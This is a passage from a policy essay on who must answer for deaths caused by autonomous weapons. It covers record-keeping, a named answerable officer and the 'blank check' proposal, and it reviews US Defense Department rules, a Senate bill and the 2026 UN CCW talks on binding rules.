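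Keeping records has drawbacks. The enemy may capture them and learn how the weapon works. Officers may write their orders to satisfy a future investigator instead of to guide an operator. A more serious drawback is that the army holds the evidence against itself and can lose it. Amoroso and Tamburrini take up a suggestion by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann that states should keep records of every engagement and release them to a treaty organisation if there is enough evidence of illegal autonomous operation. A state could still refuse to release them. In a claim between states, a tribunal might count a missing record against the state that should have kept it, but a criminal court could not fairly do this to an officer who had no control over the archive.

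### A named officer who must explain

Investigators cannot learn from a log why an attack was worth the risk. Armies could therefore name one officer for each order who must explain the attack afterwards, first to investigators and then, as far as secrecy allows, to the families. She need not have made every choice, but she would need the test reports, the power to refuse the launch, and the right to demand answers from everyone who contributed. Where eight people prepare a strike and nobody checks the whole, this would make one officer responsible for checking it.

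Some researchers hope that weapons will explain more. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a system to give reasons for its choices in terms its users can understand, though they conceded that deep neural networks, the software behind most image recognition, were mostly unable to do so. Even a perfect explanation might show only that an object had the shape and heat of a fuel tank, and not why the army wanted fuel tanks destroyed in a district full of flats, so the people who own and use the system must answer for that.

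An honest explanation may amount to a confession, so an officer who expects a trial will probably take her lawyer's advice and say nothing. Civil aviation eases this problem by separating inquiries into the causes of an accident from those that assign blame. An army could do the same, but prosecutors might then be unable to use what the officer told the inquiry into causes.

The officer may also become the person everyone blames. Bo warns that the rules should prevent responsibility from falling on the wrong party as well as from disappearing. Her duty should therefore be to find out and reply. If she can show that she asked the test team about houses and received no answer, the test team must answer instead. Filler divides the remaining responsibility in much the same way, holding developers responsible for design limits they could foresee, operators for how they use the system, commanders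 for authorising it and states for the rules.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

An autonomous weapon can still kill someone even when everyone involved did their job. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) propose that a person of high military or political standing sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever autonomous robots do, even without any other causal connection to it. In return, the signatory enjoys the prestige of the office.

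They compare the connection to that between the word "chair" and chairs, which exists only because people agree on it. They admit that assigning responsibility in this way resembles scapegoating, but they think informed consent makes it fair. Their argument concerns machines that choose their own ends, like those Sparrow discusses, and they do not endorse such robots. They thought people could already be held responsible in the usual way for the weapons that existed when they wrote.

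The proposal would guarantee that an identifiable person was answerable for every death. Its defenders add that it would deter recklessness, because a minister who must answer for every robot has a strong reason to reject unreliable ones. But it could encourage recklessness among everyone below the minister, because they would know that the minister had already agreed to take the blame.

Sparrow, whom Danaher quotes, had already objected to holding officers "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". Consent does not remove this objection. If a court let a man volunteer to serve his guilty brother's prison sentence, the volunteer would still be innocent and the guilty brother would go free. Officers' consent is also doubtful when promotion depends on signing.

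A narrower version avoids most of these problems. Some philosophers argue that people can take on answerability alone, before or after the harm, without making themselves liable to blame. An official can promise to explain, apologise, compensate and resign if necessary, even if she doesn't deserve punishment. Filler describes a similar practice in the US Navy. If a ship collides through negligence while the captain is asleep, the captain loses the command, because authority over the ship carries responsibility for it. The punishment is limited to the post, and even then the Navy assumes that the captain should have built a crew that could manage alone. Accepting responsibility in advance seems a reasonable way to decide who must resign, but using it to decide who goes to prison would produce a scapegoat.

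### What armies have tried

Parts of several proposals are already in use, usually without the feature that would do most to make someone answer.

| Proposal | What exists | What remains on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Advance control directives | Australia lists checks from a weapon's design to its use, which Devitt would build on | The signed directive |
| Limits on targets, area, time and number | Operators can confine weapons such as Brimstone to a box on the map | Agreed maximums for how long and how widely a weapon may search |
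| Control that varies with the mission | Britain changed Brimstone for Afghanistan | The five levels, with exceptions agreed between states |
| Planners and designers working together | Armies plan attacks and review new weapons | A single process that joins the two |
| Training for foresight | Simulators and war games | A test of foresight that an officer must pass before using a weapon |
| Fresh authorisation and aborting | Some weapons wait or return when they lose contact | Aborting as the default for offensive weapons |
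| Records | Australia's system calls for an auditable trail of decisions | A right for outsiders to see it |
| A named officer | Naval captains answer for their ships | A duty to explain each strike to the families |
| Responsibility accepted in advance | Nothing closer than the captain's position | The blank check |

Brimstone is the most persuasive of these precedents because an air force changed a working weapon so that a person could choose the target. Most of the others show only that armies can do something similar, not that officers who work under such rules take more care or give better explanations.

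### Two versions of one order

An officer planning a mission like the one in Zaporizhzhia could write, "Disrupt fuel supplies in the city tonight with available drones." If people die, an investigator can ask what she meant by "fuel supplies." She could truthfully reply that her staff chose the station, her staff that the software chose the tank, and the engineer that nobody mentioned a city.

An answerable version of the order would take about a page. The entries below are invented.

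| Part of the order | Entry | What an investigator can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Deny fuel to an enemy transport unit until Friday | Do the unit's vehicles run on propane? |
| Target | Two propane tanks at one named station, and nothing else | Why these tanks? |
| Grounds | An observer saw the unit refuel there on 4 July; Captain B checked the report at 22:00 | Was the report true, and did anyone look for evidence against it? |
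| Time and number | One drone, one attack, between 02:00 and 02:20 | Why this hour, and who authorised any other drones? |
| Software | Version 7, match threshold 0.9; one trial flight in ten hit an obstacle | Why send it among buildings? |
| People at risk | One attendant, and up to five people nearby if it crashes | Why was the fuel worth that? |
| Breaking off | If it has not found the tanks by 02:20, it lands in the field to the east | Did the software contain this rule? |
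| Translation | Captain B compared the machine's settings with this order at 01:15 | Do the two match? |
| Author | Major A, who will explain the attack | What was your reason? |

Writing the order this way may change the plan before anyone launches the attack. Military lorries mostly run on diesel, so an officer who has to write her purpose next to the words "propane tanks" may notice that the attack would not achieve it. She also has to write down how many people she expects to endanger. People in the dice experiments could use the dial without putting the lie into words, but an officer writing this order would not have the comfort of leaving her intentions unstated.

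The form might take an hour to complete, and a busy staff may copy last week's entries. An officer can also lie on it. But an investigator can check a copied or false entry, and the form identifies the person to ask about it. The vague order contains no statement definite enough to be false.

A complete form does not make an attack lawful. If the station served only civilians, an honest officer would have had nothing to write under "Grounds", and Captain B could have approved the settings only with that line blank.

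## What governments require of commanders and operators

An army could adopt the one-page order, with Major A's name on the last line, without waiting for a new law. American policy and the text that governments agreed at the United Nations in September 2026 both call for human judgment and treat people as responsible for what weapons do. But neither identifies the person who must answer for the deaths if an officer sets a goal, the enemy jams the weapon's radio, and the weapon then kills people while pursuing that goal.

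### The American directive

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Michael Horowitz had the job of updating the directive as a Pentagon official in 2022. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he says the drafters wanted it to adapt to new technologies. This flexibility is useful because a crew defending a ship cannot study each missile, while an officer attacking a district usually has time to ask who lives there. But it gives investigators no clear standard for showing that a commander's or operator's judgment fell short.

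The directive also imposes a duty of "appropriate care" on everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon. They must follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. In the fuel-tank case, this duty covers the officer who set the goal, even if she never touched the controls, as well as the operator who launched the weapon and the superior who approved its use. The directive does not require any of the three to explain the attack afterwards. Its ethical principles add only that the department's personnel remain responsible for how they develop and use AI.

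Suppose the officer allows the weapon to attack from noon until one o'clock. The enemy jams the radio at 12:20, families arrive beside a tank at 12:30, and the weapon strikes at 12:40. The weapon is still within its assigned time and district, so the directive's rule about breaking off or asking the operator does not stop it. If the officer had made radio contact one of the limits, the weapon would have had to break off at 12:20. The directive seems to let her decide whether losing contact ends the attack, and if the weapon offered that setting, she should have to explain why she left it off.

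The directive lists jamming and poor communications among the causes of failure that designers must guard against. Designers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the aims of the mission, but the directive gives no number for these levels.

Under US Department of Defense policy, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must do so again before the forces field it, unless an exemption applies. A substantial change to the weapon's software, targets or surroundings requires new approval. Combatant commanders, who run American operations in a particular region or field, must use weapons in a way that fits how the department tested them. In the strike on the flats, nobody had tested the fuel-tank software near houses, so an American commander who sent it there would arguably have breached this rule. The officials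 approve a type of weapon and never see the order for a particular attack. The deputy secretary of defense can waive their review if the military need is urgent.

The rule on fresh approval is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's request for swarms that adjust their own target classes during a mission. If the software added a class that the reviewers had not considered, the weapon might fall outside its approval while nobody was in contact with it.

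### "A human in the loop"

A Pentagon official told NOTUS in June 2026 that responsibility for the lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". This position covers the officer who set the goal and rules out blaming the software. But the chain of command runs from the operator up to the president, and everyone in it can blame someone else.

The official also said that, under the directive, an operator "has always been in the loop". That is wrong, because the directive provides a procedure for approving weapons that attack without further action by an operator. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an American colonel who made the same mistake in 2021, when he said that Pentagon policy required a human to authorise each engagement at some point, and calls him "simply wrong". People who believe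 that an operator approves every strike will look for the one who approved a bad strike. If the weapon was out of contact, no operator approved it, and whoever launched the weapon may be blamed for a target their superiors chose.

A person in the loop may also have bad information. NOTUS reports that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it may not cover some software used to prepare an attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating software that combines sensor data, selects targets and determines when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. More of the people who shape a goal before launch would then have the same duties as those who launch the weapon.

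### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is meant to speed up the use of AI while respecting "the chain of command and operational authorities". The sentence that makes commanders and heads of agencies "responsible and accountable" concerns censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the privacy of Americans, so it would not help civilians abroad, such as families beside a fuel tank.

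The memorandum's definition of "controllability" is more relevant. It requires that people be able to monitor what AI systems do and correct it, which is impossible with a weapon that has lost contact. Read strictly, the requirement would rule out weapons without a radio link, which is unlikely to be the intent of a memorandum about faster adoption. A revised directive could resolve this by stating what must replace monitoring once the link fails, such as a rule that makes the weapon abort by itself.

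A week later, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) argued that weakening safeguards in a hurried revision could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians. An ally might then close its bases or airspace to American forces, so an enemy would have a reason to trick a weapon into causing such an incident. He asked six questions, including whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing and responding to civilian harm, but did not ask who would answer for a particular strike. He had not received a reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week.

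Horowitz was less worried about the revision, because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. They probably do, but a reliable weapon will carry out bad goals as well as good ones. He also saw an opportunity for Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the revision or what it changed, so the 2023 rules may no longer be current. Just Security still treated the update as pending in late July, before the deadline. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, does not mention a new directive, but this is weak evidence either way because the report is about a different reform.

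The reform would put the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, which the Pentagon wants to start operating by 1 October 2027. According to Vincent, its mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. The planners also aim to direct the armed services on robotics career fields by 4 December. This could eventually give operators a shared professional standard that investigators could apply. None of the deadlines Vincent lists concerns responsibility for strikes.

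### The Senate's defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further than the directive in its draft of the annual defence bill, completed on 10 June. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that weapons would have to let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". "Ultimate" suggests that one particular person must finally be responsible. But the phrase covers both commanders and operators, and an operator could reasonably say that the commander who chose the goal had ultimate responsibility.

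The bill's practical requirements would do more. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end its attack, and the weapon would have to give them enough data to monitor it. It is unclear how these rules would apply once the enemy had jammed the radio. If they require only an abort system, the officer could send the weapon into jamming and lose the use of that system within minutes. She could not launch the weapon there if the rules require a working link throughout.

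The armed forces would also have to record the data and logic behind the selection of targets, and collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses centrally. These reports would make it harder for a commander to plead ignorance, because before launching a drone she could find out that another brigade's drone of the same model had crashed. If a weapon destroys itself while out of contact, though, the data on its final choice may be lost unless the army finds the wreckage.

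Two other features could weaken these gains. The committee would make the Pentagon's testing office responsible for ensuring that weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The bill would also create a command to train forces and write doctrine for autonomous systems, but that command would use the systems through other commands. The people who knew a weapon's limits might then work in a different organisation from those who chose its goals, as the testers and the staff officer did before the strike on the flats.

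Under the House committee's version, the Pentagon would have to consider many of the same issues when updating its directive, but would have more freedom. Liang wrote in the summer that it was uncertain whether the Senate's provisions would pass Congress.

### The United Nations text

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In 2023 they told a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), but did not decide what kind of instrument it would be. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

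Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the resulting report the following week. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the report requires control and human judgment to ensure that attacks comply with the law of war. It also requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect, and includes measures on responsibility and accountability.

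Italy's delegate said that people exercise this control "directly or indirectly". If setting a goal counts as indirect control, an officer cannot deny responsibility merely because software chose the tank. But an army could then describe an attack as controlled even when nobody was able to stop it. Turkey's delegate went further on the day the group adopted the report, saying that the text did not require constant, direct control at every phase of use, according to a United Nations transcript of the meeting. Turkey also understood the text to allow autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within limits a human had authorised beforehand. The chair agreed to record the statement, but that does not make it the group's view.

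The chair also explained that whether the text covers a weapon depends on what the weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. The text treats attacks on a "specific group of targets" separately, but only if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they choose a class, such as "fuel tanks in this district", and the weapon selects which objects in it to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous. The strike in Zaporizhzhia is as hard to classify under this text as under the Pentagon's definitions, because the classification depends on whether the operators had picked out particular tanks.

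The group's draft of March 2026 recognised that people cannot transfer responsibility and accountability to machines, and it referred to a "chain of human command and control", according to the *Statement on Box V* (2026) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. The coalition welcomed the first point but argued that responsibility means little without meaningful human control. The draft's wording has the same weakness as the Pentagon official's statement, because it rules out holding the machine responsible but does not specify which people are.

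The final report then left out some provisions that would have helped an investigator choose. Brazil's delegate said that every earlier version had mentioned traceability, the ability to reconstruct how an attack came about, but that the last one did not. References to reliability and predictability were also gone. Mexico wanted stronger provisions on traceability and accountability, and Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgment in practice. Austria blamed a few delegations for last-minute changes. France was more satisfied overall, but it listed the practical side of accountability and limits on weapons that change their own mission settings among the subjects still to be settled.

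These omissions matter most when contact is lost, because investigators then have no operator's account of the attack and depend on whatever records exist.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The member states met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted to negotiate a binding protocol, according to the legal news site JURIST. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law covers these weapons.

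Magnus Løvold of Lex International, who supports a treaty, described how the proposal changed over the last two days. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports these stages:

| Time | What the proposal would have states do |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" a protocol, or "consider and formulate" one or more instruments; both versions still in brackets |
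| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates could explain |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate" an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

States adopted the last version. The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Løvold says that Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". In Løvold's view, the result is a process that Russia or the United States can veto at any point. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called it a "significant step forward". The new mandate goes modestly further than the old one, because it covers the instrument itself rather than a list of elements. But nothing obliges states to include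 a rule on who answers for an attack, or to accept such a rule as law.

The ICRC said it "regrets" the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Its position offers the clearest answer to the problem of lost contact. In its view, the attacker's legal duties apply from the moment of activation, so losing contact later does not release the officer who set the goal. This leaves open who must speak to the families if several people activated the weapon together. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, goes further and calls for a ban on autonomous weapons designed to attack people.

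### The case against binding rules

States that oppose a treaty do not deny human responsibility for autonomous weapons. In September, Russia's delegate said that the law of war applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no "convincing arguments" for new limits or bans. He thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does. He also called human control an important safeguard, but said that each state should choose its "specific forms and methods".

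Much of this states the law correctly. The people who sent the drone to the gas station in Zaporizhzhia already had a duty under existing law to check that the station was a military target. The problem is the last point, that each state may choose its own form of control. A commander could say that his state's chosen form was picking the station before launch, even though nobody could stop the drone afterwards. Existing law would still bind him, but investigators would have no agreed standard for judging whether his control was adequate. Austria's delegate warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" for much the same reason.

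The United States was more cautious. Its delegate praised the paragraphs on control and human judgment, but said that experts needed more time to explain how existing rules apply and when a state should review a weapon it has modified. The delegate also wanted states to exchange information voluntarily about their practice. An agreed explanation of what a commander must check before losing contact with a weapon could help even if it were not binding. But a state that kept its practice secret or did not follow the explanation would face no new legal consequence.

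Turkey did not want the group's work to lead to a binding instrument or become the basis for one. It also said that the word "must" in the report only restated obligations each state already had. On that reading, an officer's duties would depend partly on which treaties her government had joined, and Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I. India worried about stigmatising new technologies and wanted rules to reflect states' different security situations, but it supported further talks.

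Britain and China welcomed the report and spoke in September mainly about how to continue the work. China supported developing rules by consensus, and Britain wanted to keep the discussions grounded in the law of war. Neither addressed who should be held responsible for an attack. Cuba did so in general terms, saying that no algorithm can replace the legal and ethical obligations of states and individuals.

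Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Singapore's delegate had already made the main argument against this, which is that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use these weapons did not join. A treaty without Russia would not have bound the people who launched the drone at Zaporizhzhia. It could still require member states' armies to name, before each launch, the officer who will be responsible for the goal if contact is lost. Any of these armies could also adopt that rule without a treaty.
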